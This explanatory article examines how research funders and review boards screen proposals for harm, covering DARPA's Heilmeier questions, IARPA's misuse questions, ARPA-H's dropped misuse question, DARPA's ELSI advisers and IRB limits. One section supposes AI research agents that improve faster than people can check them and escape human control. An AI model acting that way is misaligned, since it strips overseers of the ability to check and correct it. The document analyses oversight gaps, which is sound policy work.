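# Question sets that research funders use to screen for dangerous research

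## What is a screening question set, and what can it decide?

A screening question set is a fixed list of questions that everyone who asks a research funder for money, or a review board for permission, has to answer. In screening, officials or outside experts read the answers before the work starts and can approve the proposal, change it, refer it to someone else or refuse it. The funders include government agencies, foundations and the European Commission. The boards include institutional review boards (IRBs), the US committees that review research on human subjects.

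These lists were written for different purposes, and one that helps an agency pick projects that will work may be no use for keeping a pathogen inside the laboratory. George Heilmeier, who ran the US defense research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions about a project's aims, costs and prospects. The agency still uses them for every program it considers, according to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily, that can rule out federal money for an experiment.

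### The path of a proposal

Suppose a university group wants to train an AI model that designs proteins. Before the group writes a proposal, someone has already decided to fund such work. At DARPA this is the job of a program manager, who designs a research program and chooses whom to fund. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* says these managers "conceive, plan, and oversee" the agency's high-risk projects. A question at this stage can redirect a whole program at little cost, because nobody has hired staff or bought equipment yet. But the manager has very little to examine, because the goal is known but the methods, and often the people, are not.

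The group then applies for funding. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives applicants at least 90 days to prepare a proposal after it announces a funding opportunity. For some types of proposal, *Chapter I*, the part of NSF's proposal guide that covers steps before submission, requires the applicant to send a short concept outline and get a program officer's agreement by email before submitting the full version. The officer checks whether the idea suits the funding opportunity, which has little to do with whether the research is dangerous. Still, an idea can end at this stage without a formal refusal.

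Merit review comes next. At NSF, a program officer reads the proposal, usually with outside experts, who judge its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts" (its potential effect on society). The program officer then recommends an award or a refusal to a division director, but only a separate grants officer can commit the money. NSF used to ask for at least three reviews in most cases. It relaxed this in late 2025 to give program officers more flexibility, according to the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF peer review process*. As a result, fewer outsiders may now read the protein proposal before an official decides on it.

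Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, answer ethics questions when they apply. According to the University of Zurich's *UZH HE Factsheet Ethics*, however, the ethics assessment follows the scientific evaluation and covers only projects that pass it. Applicants therefore already have good reason to expect funding by the time ethics experts review their project.

The award comes with conditions. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) warns applicants that their ethics answers will become part of the grant agreement and can become binding obligations that officials later check or audit. Renewal gives a funder another chance to ask questions, now with the group's results to consider. For the protein model, this may be too late if the group has already put the model online.

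### Four features of a question set

To compare question sets, it helps to know who answers them, who checks the answers, what sends a proposal to closer review, and what follows from that review.

Applicants to Horizon Europe fill in a table of yes/no questions, and if they answer yes to any, they write a self-assessment of their proposal's risks. According to *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), ethics experts then clear the proposals that raise no issues and flag the rest. If an issue is serious or complex, the proposal goes to at least four external experts, who can clear it, ask for more information or attach requirements, such as appointing an independent ethics adviser. The procedure favours conditions over refusal, because these experts cannot declare a proposal ethically unacceptable without a second assessment, which takes place only in exceptional cases.

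The US policy on high-risk biology is stricter. The researcher attests in writing whether the work meets the government's definition of dangerous research, the institution certifies the answer, and the funding agency and an independent body check it. Work that meets the definition gets no federal money. But a refusal only withholds the funder's money, and the US government acknowledges that stopping all such research, whoever pays for it, would take further legislation.

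An open question, such as the fifth on Heilmeier's list, "What are the risks?", lets the applicant decide what to cover. The answer can reveal a hazard that no official had thought of, if the applicant thinks of it and is willing to write it down.

A yes/no checklist is quicker to process and harder to dodge. The Slovak Academy of Sciences' *Ethics Issues table*, a 2026 form on the Horizon Europe model, includes the question "Does this activity involve the development, deployment and/or use of Artificial Intelligence?" The protein group has to tick yes, and so does a historian who transcribes old letters with a language model. Reviewers can't tell from the tick alone which of the two to worry about, so they have to rely on the explanation the applicant writes afterwards.

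A trigger list names the materials, experiments or outcomes that send a proposal to closer review. One entry on the US list is a change in the range of hosts that a biological agent can infect. Applicants and reviewers know what to look for, but screening can miss a danger that isn't on the list. Many funders therefore combine different types of questions. The Slovak table, for instance, ends with a box of up to 1,000 characters for any other ethics issue.

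### Failure risk and harm risk

On funders' forms, "risk" often means failure risk, the risk that a project does not achieve its aim. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Programme Specific Application Form* (2025) defines a critical risk as a plausible event that would seriously hinder the project in reaching its goals. NSF appears to mean this kind of risk when it encourages "high-risk, high-payoff" proposals, as does DARPA when it introduces Heilmeier's questions by saying that big rewards mean big risks. Harm risk, by contrast, is the risk that a project hurts people outside it, whether by accident, through misuse or because it succeeds.

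A project's risk of failing and its risk of causing harm can move in opposite directions. A protein model that will probably never work has a high risk of failure and, for the same reason, little capacity to hurt anyone. A model that is sure to work looks safe on the application form but may be more dangerous. The European Commission's form does require applicants who build AI systems to show that the systems will minimize unintended harm. But applicants can correctly fill in the critical risks on the form by listing late deliveries and staff shortages.

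Harm risk itself needs dividing, because different people are competent to judge different parts of it. The U.S. Government distinguishes biosafety, which is about unintentional exposure and release, from biosecurity, which is about theft, misuse and intentional release. A laboratory safety officer can judge whether the protein group handles its samples properly, but it takes someone who knows what attackers want and already have to judge whether a stranger could use the model to design a toxin.

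Research is dual use if people can use it for both good and harmful ends, as with protein design. In EU forms, however, the term often means military use, so a group with no military application in mind may truthfully answer no to a dual-use question even though its research could be misused.

Research can also cause harm when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. In one of its AI questions, the European Commission asks whether a system could have negative social or environmental effects "either through intended applications or plausible alternative uses". Its examples include effects on the labour market and mass surveillance. A system can put people out of work by doing their jobs well. The question is awkward for applicants because an honest answer may require them to describe their own project's aim as harmful.

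### Hit rate and false alarm rate

The hit rate of a screening process is the share of dangerous proposals that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless proposals that it flags. If reviewers' skill stays the same, lowering the threshold for suspicion raises both rates.

When danger is rare, even a fairly accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through an example with 10,000 employees, of whom 20 are serious security violators. A lie-detector test that caught 16 of the 20 (80%) would also be expected to flag about 1,600 of the 9,980 others (about 16%), so only about one in a hundred of the people flagged would be guilty. The council assumed a more accurate test than the polygraph is likely to be, and it cautioned against taking the exact figures literally. The same arithmetic applies to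 research proposals if dangerous ones are similarly rare, but nobody knows how rare they are. False alarms may do less harm in screening proposals, where they might mean a few weeks' delay and some paperwork, than in screening employees, where they can end a career.

Funders mostly cannot work out a hit rate, because they do not know about the misses. Refusals are a poor substitute, because counting them leaves out the applications that reviewers send back for changes. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, 2016) reports that UK health research ethics committees refused 5% of the applications that went to full committee in 2015 and sent 71% back for revision. After changes, they approved 99.9% of the applications they had sent back. Later figures are similar. Of 608 drug trials that received a provisional opinion in 2023/24,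 committees went on to approve 94% and refuse 4%, according to the Health Research Authority's *Annual report research ethics committees (RECs) England*.

A change made after review can be useful, such as a correction to a consent form, without necessarily showing that the committee found a danger. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 87% of applications that were not approved at first review had problems such as missing information, procedural violations and spelling mistakes.

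Scientists change some proposals before any reviewer sees them, and never write others. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed 82 scientists whose grants from the US National Institutes of Health, many of them for research on sexual behavior and drug use, had come under political attack. Although the institutes withdrew none of the grants, 51% of the scientists said that they now removed "red flag" words from their applications, and 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them. One said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." The percentages cannot be applied to screening, because the scientists were reacting to a political controversy rather than a question set, and only about half of those invited to take the survey replied. But scientists could well react to screening in the same ways, and a reviewer who searches proposals for particular words will miss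 the ones from which those words have been removed.

A survey about a hypothetical study offers a little evidence that review boards have this effect themselves. Relias Media's *Study*, a trade newsletter's account of the survey of 108 researchers, reports that 57% of the schizophrenia researchers would not submit the hypothetical study, which involved prisoners, to an IRB, compared with 22% of the depression researchers. Of the schizophrenia researchers who would not submit it, only a handful (23%) gave the difficulty of getting approval as a reason.

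If a question set deters someone from writing a proposal, that may be a loss or a success, depending on what the proposal would have contained. The National Research Council makes a similar point about lie detectors, which might deter some spies even if they identify few. Deterrence leaves almost no trace in a funder's records. Dangerous proposals that get through the screening are easier to look for. Under the 2026 biology policy, the U.S. Government's independent review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the "no" answers each year, which should turn up some of these proposals, at least where the auditors can recognise them.

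### Dangerous AI capability research

Dangerous AI capability research is research whose success would give AI systems the ability to cause mass harm or escape human control. The definition depends on what the finished system could do, so it can include a project with well-meaning researchers and safe methods.

An AI model that can design proteins with a chosen effect is valuable for medicine, but a sufficiently capable one might also help someone design a toxin or a more harmful virus. The U.S. government's policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work of this kind, even when researchers use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The policy does apply once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous design in the laboratory. The White House science office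 will convene a group to monitor developments in the computational work. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the policy as alluding to the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous biological projects. A group that only trains a model may therefore stay outside the ban, however capable the model is.

The other example is an agent that automates AI research by planning experiments, writing and running the code, and using the results to build better AI systems. The project need not involve pathogens or human subjects. A thief could misuse the agent, but much of the concern is about what happens if it works. AI systems might then improve faster than people can check them, and might gain abilities that nobody had planned for or knew how to control. Applicants who read "What are the risks?" as a question about failure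 would honestly answer that the agent might not work.

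## What do DARPA-style questions ask about harm?

Heilmeier wrote his questions to stop DARPA from paying for vague ideas. *Innovation's New Catechism* (Margonelli, 2023) draws on a 1991 interview in which Heilmeier compared the agency's culture to a "big cashier booth". He recalled artificial intelligence proposals that amounted to a request for money and a promise to do good things with it. So he read every proposal himself, scrawled questions on it and withheld approval until he had answers. When some DARPA directors complained that his job was to get money to good people and ask nothing, he called that irresponsible.

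Over time he settled on eight questions, which DARPA still publishes. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. What are you trying to do? (Use no jargon.)
2. How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what difference will success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
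8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it is succeeding?

None of the eight questions mentions harm to people outside the project, but two allow answers that do. A candidate could answer "What are the risks?" with ways the technology might hurt someone, or could include bad effects when describing what difference success would make. Whether candidates do so depends on how the agencies explain the questions and what they approve.

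### How a pitch is tested

At DARPA and the agencies modelled on it, a would-be program manager usually answers the questions first, before any research team has applied for money. Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' version of DARPA, from 2015 to 2018, described the process in an interview, Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023). The candidate writes a pitch around Heilmeier's questions and takes it through several rounds of review, starting with an office director who acts as gatekeeper. Matheny likened this to a cross between defending a dissertation and pitching to a venture capitalist. He said that managers get very little training and are judged mainly on whether their program wins approval.

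Much of the testing concerns whether the idea could work at all. In a question-and-answer session held by one of its technical offices, DARPA (2024) gave the example of the transporter from *Star Trek*. It is easy to explain what a transporter would do and how people travel today, but nobody has reason to think anyone could build one. If a candidate's idea is at least slightly plausible, the office works through successive drafts with them, partly to see how well they take criticism.

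Matheny put the acceptable chance of success between 5% and 50%. That range excludes programs that would have to break the laws of physics, as well as low-risk projects such as a better phone camera, which companies will make anyway. Within the range, a high risk of failure counts in a proposal's favour, and the agencies hire managers who accept that risk. ARPA-H (2026), the health research agency that the US government created in 2022 on DARPA's model, wants managers who see risk as something to "sequence and manage (not avoid)".

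This attitude is sensible for failure risk, because an agency can put the most doubtful step first and, if it fails, cancel the program and lose only the money spent so far. An agency often can't handle harm risk this way. If someone steals a weapon design halfway through a program, cancelling the rest does not recover the design.

The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?* quotes several former DARPA managers who see the list as a way to start a discussion rather than a complete test. One of them, Bob Douglass, calls it a useful first filter, after which an agency's leaders can turn to legal, ethical, safety and diplomatic questions. On this view, the list can omit harm as long as somebody asks about it later. But by then the candidate may have put a lot of work into the idea. According to Russell (2023), who managed programs at DARPA and IARPA and then helped set up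 ARPA-H, managers often need months to answer the eight questions credibly.

Russell admires the list because it makes officials decide, especially to end programs that are not working. But he has heard too many people call it merely "suggestive", and he has seen officials use it to justify decisions they had already made by instinct, when it could no longer screen anything out. He also concedes that there is too little data to know what makes these agencies succeed, so even the claim that the list helps officials pick projects that work rests largely on the opinions of people who have used it.

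### Risk read as failure

The October 2023 edition of ARPA-H's guide for candidates, *The hidden questions behind the Heilmeier Questions*, tells them to answer "What are the risks?" with "the primary reasons the program might fail to achieve its objectives". Candidates should identify the most likely or most severe of these and design the program's milestones to test them. Most of the other risks the guide suggests are also reasons the program might fail, such as teams from different fields not working well together or the American Medical Association hesitating to adopt the results.

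ARPA-H asks about harm under the heading "tangential risk". It asks whether the solution allows dual use "without potential devastating consequences", whether a less risky alternative exists and whether the program would worsen health inequities. In a further entry, on reputational risk, it asks whether people might think the government was encroaching on civil rights. The answer depends on how people see the program, which may differ from whether it actually encroaches on their rights.

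Under the question about what difference success would make, ARPA-H asks candidates to describe how the program would change the world, who would use the results, how success would affect them and whether the improvement is 2% or tenfold. Candidates could mention a harmful effect here, but the guidance doesn't prompt them to.

On its application page, *Program Manager Application*, ARPA-H expanded the risk question to ask for both the risks to the program's objectives and "any risks the program itself may present". Some readers interpret the question broadly even without this addition. *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023), a comment that the Washington think tank Institute for Progress sent to DARPA, assumes that the agency uses "What are the risks?" to judge a program's overall risks, including the risk of misuse.

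### The questions Matheny added at IARPA

Matheny thought Heilmeier's list paid too little attention to what rivals would do with a new technology. He told Statecraft that many things the US government funds get stolen, even when they are classified, and that it would be prudent to assume at least a 10% chance of theft for any secret technology. People who work behind armed guards, in rooms where they cannot bring a phone, tend to overrate the protection because it is inconvenient. IARPA kept Heilmeier's questions and added six groups of its own questions.

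Managers had to estimate how long a major rival nation would take to weaponize the technology after learning about it, and how long a terrorist group with the resources of Al Qaeda in the 2000s would take. Comparing the two estimates shows whether misuse would require a state's laboratories and factories or only a well-funded group. Asking for a length of time also makes it harder to answer with a vague assurance that misuse is unlikely.

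**Regret.** The next group of questions asks whether the United States would regret having developed the technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it, and which advantages of being first would last once a competitor caught up. These questions are meant to identify technologies that would damage the United States more than its rivals. Matheny's examples are cyberweapons, because American society is open and has many computer systems to attack, and biological weapons, because its decentralised government would struggle in an epidemic to distribute vaccines that many people might refuse. He explained the same idea to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, while running IARPA. Managers had to assume that the technology might not stay classified, so they could not simply answer that the agency would keep it secret.

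**Misreading by foreign intelligence.** Managers also had to say how a foreign intelligence service might misinterpret the program, and how to make that less likely. Even if the program fails and nothing leaks, a rival that hears of it and concludes that the United States is preparing a new offensive weapon may start building one too.

**Defense before offense.** Another question was whether IARPA could develop defensive capabilities before offensive ones, or at least alongside them. This question is about timing, and the answer may be to start a second program rather than stop the first. Institute for Progress' *How ARPA-H's Use-Inspired Research Can Accelerate Progress in Health* (2023) gives an example from computing. Researchers are developing encryption that can resist attacks by quantum computers before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's codes.

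**Barriers to copying.** Managers had to consider whether design features could make the technology harder to steal, replicate or mass-produce. Such features are easiest to add during design. Matheny regrets that nobody asked about this when engineers were developing DNA synthesizers, machines that make DNA to order. The machines went on sale without built-in safeguards, and he now regards them as potentially more destructive than a uranium enrichment plant.

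Managers had to propose exercises for a red team, a group that plays the adversary to find weaknesses, that would help to answer the other questions. They also had to name people whose criticism they would respect. These requirements reflect the fact that a manager's own answers are guesses. It is also harder for managers to dismiss critics they nominated themselves.

Most of these questions are more useful for finding harm than "What are the risks?", because they name a particular way harm could occur and have the manager assume that the technology works. But the harm nearly always comes through an adversary. None of the six groups covers accidents, or technology that hurts the public while doing what its makers intended. This is surprising, because Matheny told Eaves (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he worried more about biological accidents than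 about bioterrorism, reasoning that more people mean no harm than mean to cause it. His list for The Cipher Brief was a little broader and included any "misapplication" that could be catastrophic.

Outsiders could not have learned about the added questions from IARPA's public website. A copy of IARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* archived in December 2020 lists the agency's version of Heilmeier's questions, which has no question about misuse and even omits "What are the risks?".

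The answers to such questions could affect whether a program was secret. Before each program started, IARPA weighed the pros and cons of classifying it, which meant working out how adversaries could use the research. Matheny told Eaves that in most cases IARPA concluded the research could stay open. For example, it could publish its work on detecting natural disease outbreaks because publication would not make those outbreaks harder to detect. Other work was too early-stage for an adversary to benefit from it. The analysis sometimes contradicted his first impression that a problem was better kept secret. This is some evidence that the assessments affected decisions, but those decisions were about who could see the research, and Matheny did not name a program that IARPA had refused to start.

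### What the questions still leave out

Matheny has two criticisms of how DARPA-style agencies choose research. One is that Heilmeier's list omits the question "Would this work get done otherwise?", meaning without the agency's money. Officials tend not to examine carefully who else is funding work on the same problem or how likely they are to succeed.

He raises this mainly as a point about spending money well, but it also matters for harm. If a company is going to build a dangerous technology next year anyway, an agency that refuses to fund it prevents little and may lose the chance to add safeguards. If nobody else would build it for a decade, funding it could bring the danger forward by years. A manager who wants approval will be tempted to say that somebody else will do the work.

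ARPA-H's guide does contain a question of this type, which asks candidates to explain why the work would not be done within five years without ARPA-H. The agency asks this to make sure its money is needed. However, a convincing answer also shows that, without ARPA-H, any harm from the technology would probably not happen for at least five years. Neither edition of the guide asks candidates to draw that conclusion. John Garofolo, another former IARPA manager, wrote in a comment on the Learning Agency article that he later added a question at the US standards agency NIST about the consequences of not pursuing an idea. This question brings out what would be lost by rejecting an idea, which a list of dangers alone would not show.

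Matheny's other criticism is that people have little reason to attack their own programs. After managers have put a lot of time and money into a technology, it is awkward for them to look for ways to defeat it. Red teaming also takes time away from work that everyone agrees is part of the agency's job. The agencies usually hire outside testers, often from federally funded research centers whose income is secure enough that they can report bad news. But these testers check whether the technology works, and agencies do not typically ask them to play an enemy who has stolen it, although Matheny thinks they would be good at it.

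The Institute for Progress has the same worry. It warned DARPA that managers might be pressured to downplay the risks of projects they champion, and it proposed adding forecasts and independent reviews. Matheny's questions have the same problem. A manager whose performance depends on getting a program approved has to estimate how long terrorists would need to copy it, and a longer estimate helps the program. The manager may also leave before anyone can check the estimate, because IARPA's managers stay for at most five years and a technology can take longer than that to spread.

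### The misuse question at ARPA-H

ARPA-H started with ten questions. Eight were Heilmeier's, lightly adapted to health, and the ninth asked how the program would address cost, accessibility and user experience so that everyone could benefit. The tenth asked "How might this program be misperceived or misused" and how to prevent it.

That question seems to have come from IARPA. The Learning Agency credits Matheny with the wording and reports that ARPA-H adopted it. When Margonelli asked where it came from, people pointed her to a list that Matheny had drawn up at IARPA. The list appears at the end of *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, on how armed forces lose control of the technologies they create. The six groups of questions that Matheny described to Statecraft do not include this wording, but "misperceived" matches his question about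 foreign intelligence, and "misused" could sum up his questions about theft and weapons.

ARPA-H's shorter version did not ask candidates to estimate how long a terrorist group would need, to consider whether they would regret a leak, or to name a red team. But its 2023 guide included some harms that the IARPA questions had left out. The guide's notes on the tenth question cover privacy, cybersecurity, "bad actors", unintended consequences and built-in safety mechanisms. Candidates also had to consider how the American public, as well as other nations, might misperceive the program, and how it might be misused in ways nobody had identified yet. They probably could not say anything specific about unidentified misuses, but thinking about them might encourage general precautions such as limiting who can use a tool.

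The Institute for Progress thought it "hard to overstate the importance" of ARPA-H's decision to change a list that other agencies treat as nearly sacred. In a later comment to ARPA-H, the institute distinguished the technical risks the agency was willing to take from the risks of accidents, misperception and misuse. It recommended adding more detailed questions to the guide, including whether a less dangerous technology could do the same job, but ARPA-H did the opposite.

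ARPA-H kept the misuse question for at least two years. All ten questions appear in the University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism*, a form for researchers posted in July 2024. They were still on ARPA-H's application page when it carried a notice about a hiring freeze under a White House order of July 7, 2025. By then the agency had reworded the question about access but had changed only a word or two of the misuse question.

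The August 2026 edition of ARPA-H's guide, *The Hidden Questions Behind The Heilmeier Questions*, has only eight questions. ARPA-H removed the questions about misuse and access between July 2025 and August 2026. It also deleted the entries on tangential and reputational risk, so the guide no longer mentions dual use. ARPA-H does not explain these changes in the new edition and does not appear to have explained them elsewhere.

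Candidates also now have one page to describe their program, down from a maximum of three. ARPA-H tells them to spend 99% of it on the first four questions, with only a "very brief" answer about risks. Those who advance must say more about risks, but the extra risks the guide lists for that stage are about management and getting doctors and insurers to adopt the results.

ARPA-H's reviewers may still ask about misuse. The 2026 guide tells candidates to expect further feedback during the process, and according to ARPA-H's *What is a Program Manager?*, each manager has to present the finished concept to the Director's Office for approval. In 2023 every candidate had to write about misuse, but now a candidate can submit a pitch without considering it, and the subject comes up only if the candidate or an official raises it.

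### DARPA's ethics advisers

DARPA has kept Heilmeier's eight questions and deals with harm mainly through a separate process it calls ELSI, short for ethical, legal and societal implications. Some programs had their own ELSI advisers before the agency tried to extend the process to all of them. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) describes three of these early programs. Safe Genes developed ways to control and reverse genome editing, including gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. URSA aimed to help soldiers identify hostile people in cities. In the Moment studies what makes people trust a human decision-maker, to build algorithms that decide in a similar way. Medical, scientific, legal or ethics experts helped each program's manager and research teams find and reduce possible problems.

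In 2024 DARPA appointed the law professor Rebecca Crootof as its first ELSI visiting scholar, for one year, to make this kind of advice routine. She explained the process on a Lawfare podcast, *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024). While a manager is still designing a program and choosing its measures of success, the program team meets Crootof or an outside expert in the subject. The adviser first makes sure they understand the problem and the proposed solutions. The group then discusses what could come up during the program, such as rules on animal research or the approval a medical device will eventually need.

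Next, they assume that the program has met all its technical goals and that people are using the technology. They discuss who would benefit, who could get hurt, who might feel threatened and who might want access. They also consider how people might turn the technology into a weapon for or against the United States, where errors could arise and which countermeasures might be worth developing. The adviser writes up the conversation and makes recommendations. These may be as simple as talking to the agency's privacy staff or lawyers, or may include changing the program's measures of success or setting up a working group of people the technology would affect.

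This covers more than either Heilmeier's list or Matheny's additions because it includes accidents and side effects as well as adversaries. It also involves someone who did not write the pitch. But Crootof described her role as giving advice and did not mention a power to refuse. She wanted to make programs better, and did not see herself as an adversary or as "the fun police". She also worried that the process could become a formality, and said it would be a failure if staff filled in the worksheet and considered the job done.

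The interviewer, Kevin Frazier, asked whether this advice comes early enough for advisers to question starting a program at all. His example was a $78 million DARPA program to develop more efficient AI chips, which some might see as adding to an arms race. Crootof replied that advisers do consider whether to go ahead, by comparing the benefits and risks with those of work others are already doing. This is close to the question Matheny found missing from Heilmeier's list. Crootof added that one also has to consider the consequences of not going ahead. She did not give an example of a program DARPA had decided against.

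DARPA's *Introducing ELSI* (2024) reports about 50 new programs a year, in fields from biology to computing. Crootof trained outside consultants to help with the workload, partly because they could ask questions she would not have known to ask.

DARPA seems to have continued the work since then. DARPA's *Visiting Scholar*, a job notice for the 2025 post, offers another one-year term and mentions ELSI advisers and a facilitator who work with program managers. A contractor, Strategic Analysis, has advertised for an analyst to support an ELSI team covering all of DARPA's technical offices. In 2026 the agency's research page still describes support from a visiting scholar but names no one. DARPA does not appear to publish how many programs its advisers have reviewed or what they recommended.

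### Programs changed or dropped

The best evidence that such questions have changed a program is a story Crootof told on the podcast. Before she became visiting scholar, she served on an advisory group for a DARPA program that she did not name. DARPA had planned to compare one track of the program that followed the group's advice with another that did not. It had to give up the comparison because the research teams kept wanting to adopt the recommendations, which they considered good engineering. The team that adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet all its technical goals and go on to the next phase.

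So the advice did change what the teams built. It is much less clear that the advice caused the one team's success, since a well-run team may be both more willing to take advice and more likely to meet its targets. The story also describes how well the technology worked, but not which harms, if any, the advice prevented. Teams have good reason to accept suggestions that improve their product, so a harder test would be whether they accept advice that would make it less capable or mean not building it.

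No public record seems to exist of DARPA, IARPA or ARPA-H dropping a program because of an answer to a question about harm, but it may have happened. Some of IARPA's work is classified, and Crootof could not discuss programs that were still being developed, which is when an agency would be most likely to drop one. Russell says the agencies' secrecy and rapid staff turnover make their decisions difficult to study.

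The people who promote these questions seldom present refusing to fund research as the goal. Matheny did not think the funders of the early internet would have turned it down if they had foreseen that authoritarian governments would use it for censorship and disinformation. He thought they could have built in some defenses, such as making it harder for senders to disguise where their data came from. The Institute for Progress praises DARPA for a similar precaution, the limits on speed and altitude in commercial GPS equipment, though it does not connect them with any list of questions.

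## Why do human-subjects review boards leave out risks to society?

An institutional review board (IRB) can refuse a study, which DARPA's ethics advisers seem unable to do. Researchers covered by the federal rules may not start without the board's approval. But those rules direct the board to protect the people being studied and to ignore what society may later do with the results.

### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

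In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama. It enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with the disease and some without. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the men did not get it until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. The act required institutions seeking federal health funding for research on people to set up institutional review boards (IRBs).

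The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, trace review committees to a 1966 policy that required one at every institution with a Public Health Service grant. The surgeon general soon clarified that the policy also covered the social sciences, while noting that much social research poses "no personal risk" to the subject. The Service's own Tuskegee study continued for six years after the policy began.

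The 1974 act also created a national commission, which described IRB review in a 1978 Federal Register report as the main way of protecting subjects' rights. A year later the commission published the Belmont Report, which sets out three principles (US health department (HHS), *Read the Belmont Report*). Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm to subjects where possible and maximizing the benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

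The commission did consider wider consequences. Under the principle of beneficence, it asked researchers and their institutions to weigh the risks and benefits of each project. It left the longer-term risks of new knowledge to "members of the larger society", without naming anyone to assess them.

HHS rewrote its regulations in 1981. In 1991, HHS and other federal agencies adopted a shared version, the Common Rule, which they last revised in 2017 and 2018.

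### The questions a board must answer

The approval criteria are in section 46.111 of the health department's regulations (45 CFR 46.111), reproduced in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Turned into questions, they are:

1. Does the study keep risks to subjects to a minimum, through sound design and, where possible, procedures the subjects would undergo anyway?
2. Are the remaining risks to subjects reasonable, given the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce?
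3. Is the choice of subjects fair?
4. Will the researchers seek informed consent?
5. Will they document it, or do they have a valid reason not to?
6. Where appropriate, will they monitor the data to keep subjects safe?
7. Where appropriate, will they protect subjects' privacy and keep the data confidential?

Studies of children, prisoners and others who are easy to pressure also need extra safeguards.

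The board answers the questions using facts the researcher supplies, and a "no" to any question is enough to block approval. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. For many low-risk studies, a single experienced member can approve on the board's behalf, but only the full board can refuse.

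When judging risks under the second question, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* shows that the same sentence was still in the Justice Department's version of the rule in July 2026.

Suppose psychologists want to study how people form associations between memories. The board would ask whether the tests might distress the volunteers and who would see their answers, but not whether advertisers could use the findings to manipulate shoppers.

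The instruction makes the second question lopsided. The board may count the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour, and much of that importance comes from how people will use it later, but the board may not count harmful uses against the study. For example, if researchers needed blood samples from volunteers to build an AI model that designs proteins, the board could accept the discomfort of a needle for the sake of future medicines but could not refuse the study because of future toxins.

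The rule does mention people outside the study. Boards must have procedures for promptly reporting unexpected problems that involve risks to subjects "or others". A board can therefore learn of harm to a bystander after the work has started, but none of the seven approval questions covers it.

### Is the limit reasonable?

The regulation gives no reason for the instruction, but there are good arguments for it. A board can judge the risk of a blood test because doctors have done millions of them. It has no comparable record for the social effects of a discovery, and its members may know nothing about the industries or governments that will use it. If boards had to consider every conceivable use, they could find a danger in almost any study and would raise many more false alarms.

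The limit also protects research from politics. A study of whether clean needles reduce HIV infections might change drug policy, and a board member who opposed that change could call it a risk and vote against the study. Kempner's survey found that scientists censored their own work after political attacks on their grants. They would have more reason to censor it if a local committee could veto research for its likely effect on policy.

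Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, argue that leaving out risks to society creates a serious gap. They point out that a facial recognition system with no bias could still help an authoritarian government track down dissidents, even if the research harmed none of its subjects. The group, based at Stanford, built a separate review to fill the gap.

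Some harms are also much easier to foresee than others. Nobody could have listed all the effects of the early internet, but it is easy to see that a model trained to predict which molecules are poisonous could help a poisoner. Misuse in the week after a model's release probably isn't a "long-range" effect at all. The instruction is also worded as "should not", whereas the rule says that a board "shall" check the seven criteria. A board that wanted to raise an obvious danger might therefore have some room to do so, but Bernstein and colleagues report that most university IRBs treat harm to society as outside their remit.

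The arguments for the limit are mainly reasons for IRBs not to review risks to society, and are weaker as reasons for nobody to review them. In some areas of biology, other committees and policies cover accidents and misuse. AI research usually has no equivalent unless a funder or employer creates one. Microsoft created an internal ethics program in 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies. Bernstein and colleagues see an advantage in working outside the IRB system, because they can change their review as they learn, while an IRB has to follow detailed regulations that can make attention to ethics superficial.

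HHS has shown some interest in the problem. Its research protection office held workshops in 2021 on research risks to third parties and in 2024 on human-subjects research with AI, according to HHS's *Revised Common Rule Resources*.

### How an AI project ends up outside review

Removing the instruction would change little for most AI research, because most of it never reaches the seven questions. For example, the group that wants to train a protein-design model would not reach them if it used only existing data.

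The Common Rule applies if a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates the research. It usually doesn't cover a company that trains the model with its own money. The university group has a federal grant, so it meets this condition.

Next, the project has to count as research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Training a new kind of model and publishing the results would normally qualify. The rule excludes some activities, including operations that an agency has authorized in support of intelligence or defense.

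The project must also involve a human subject, which means a living person about whom the researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. The protein group's project does not meet this condition because a database of protein sequences contains no such person. This classification is correct, and it would still be correct if the model were designed to produce toxins.

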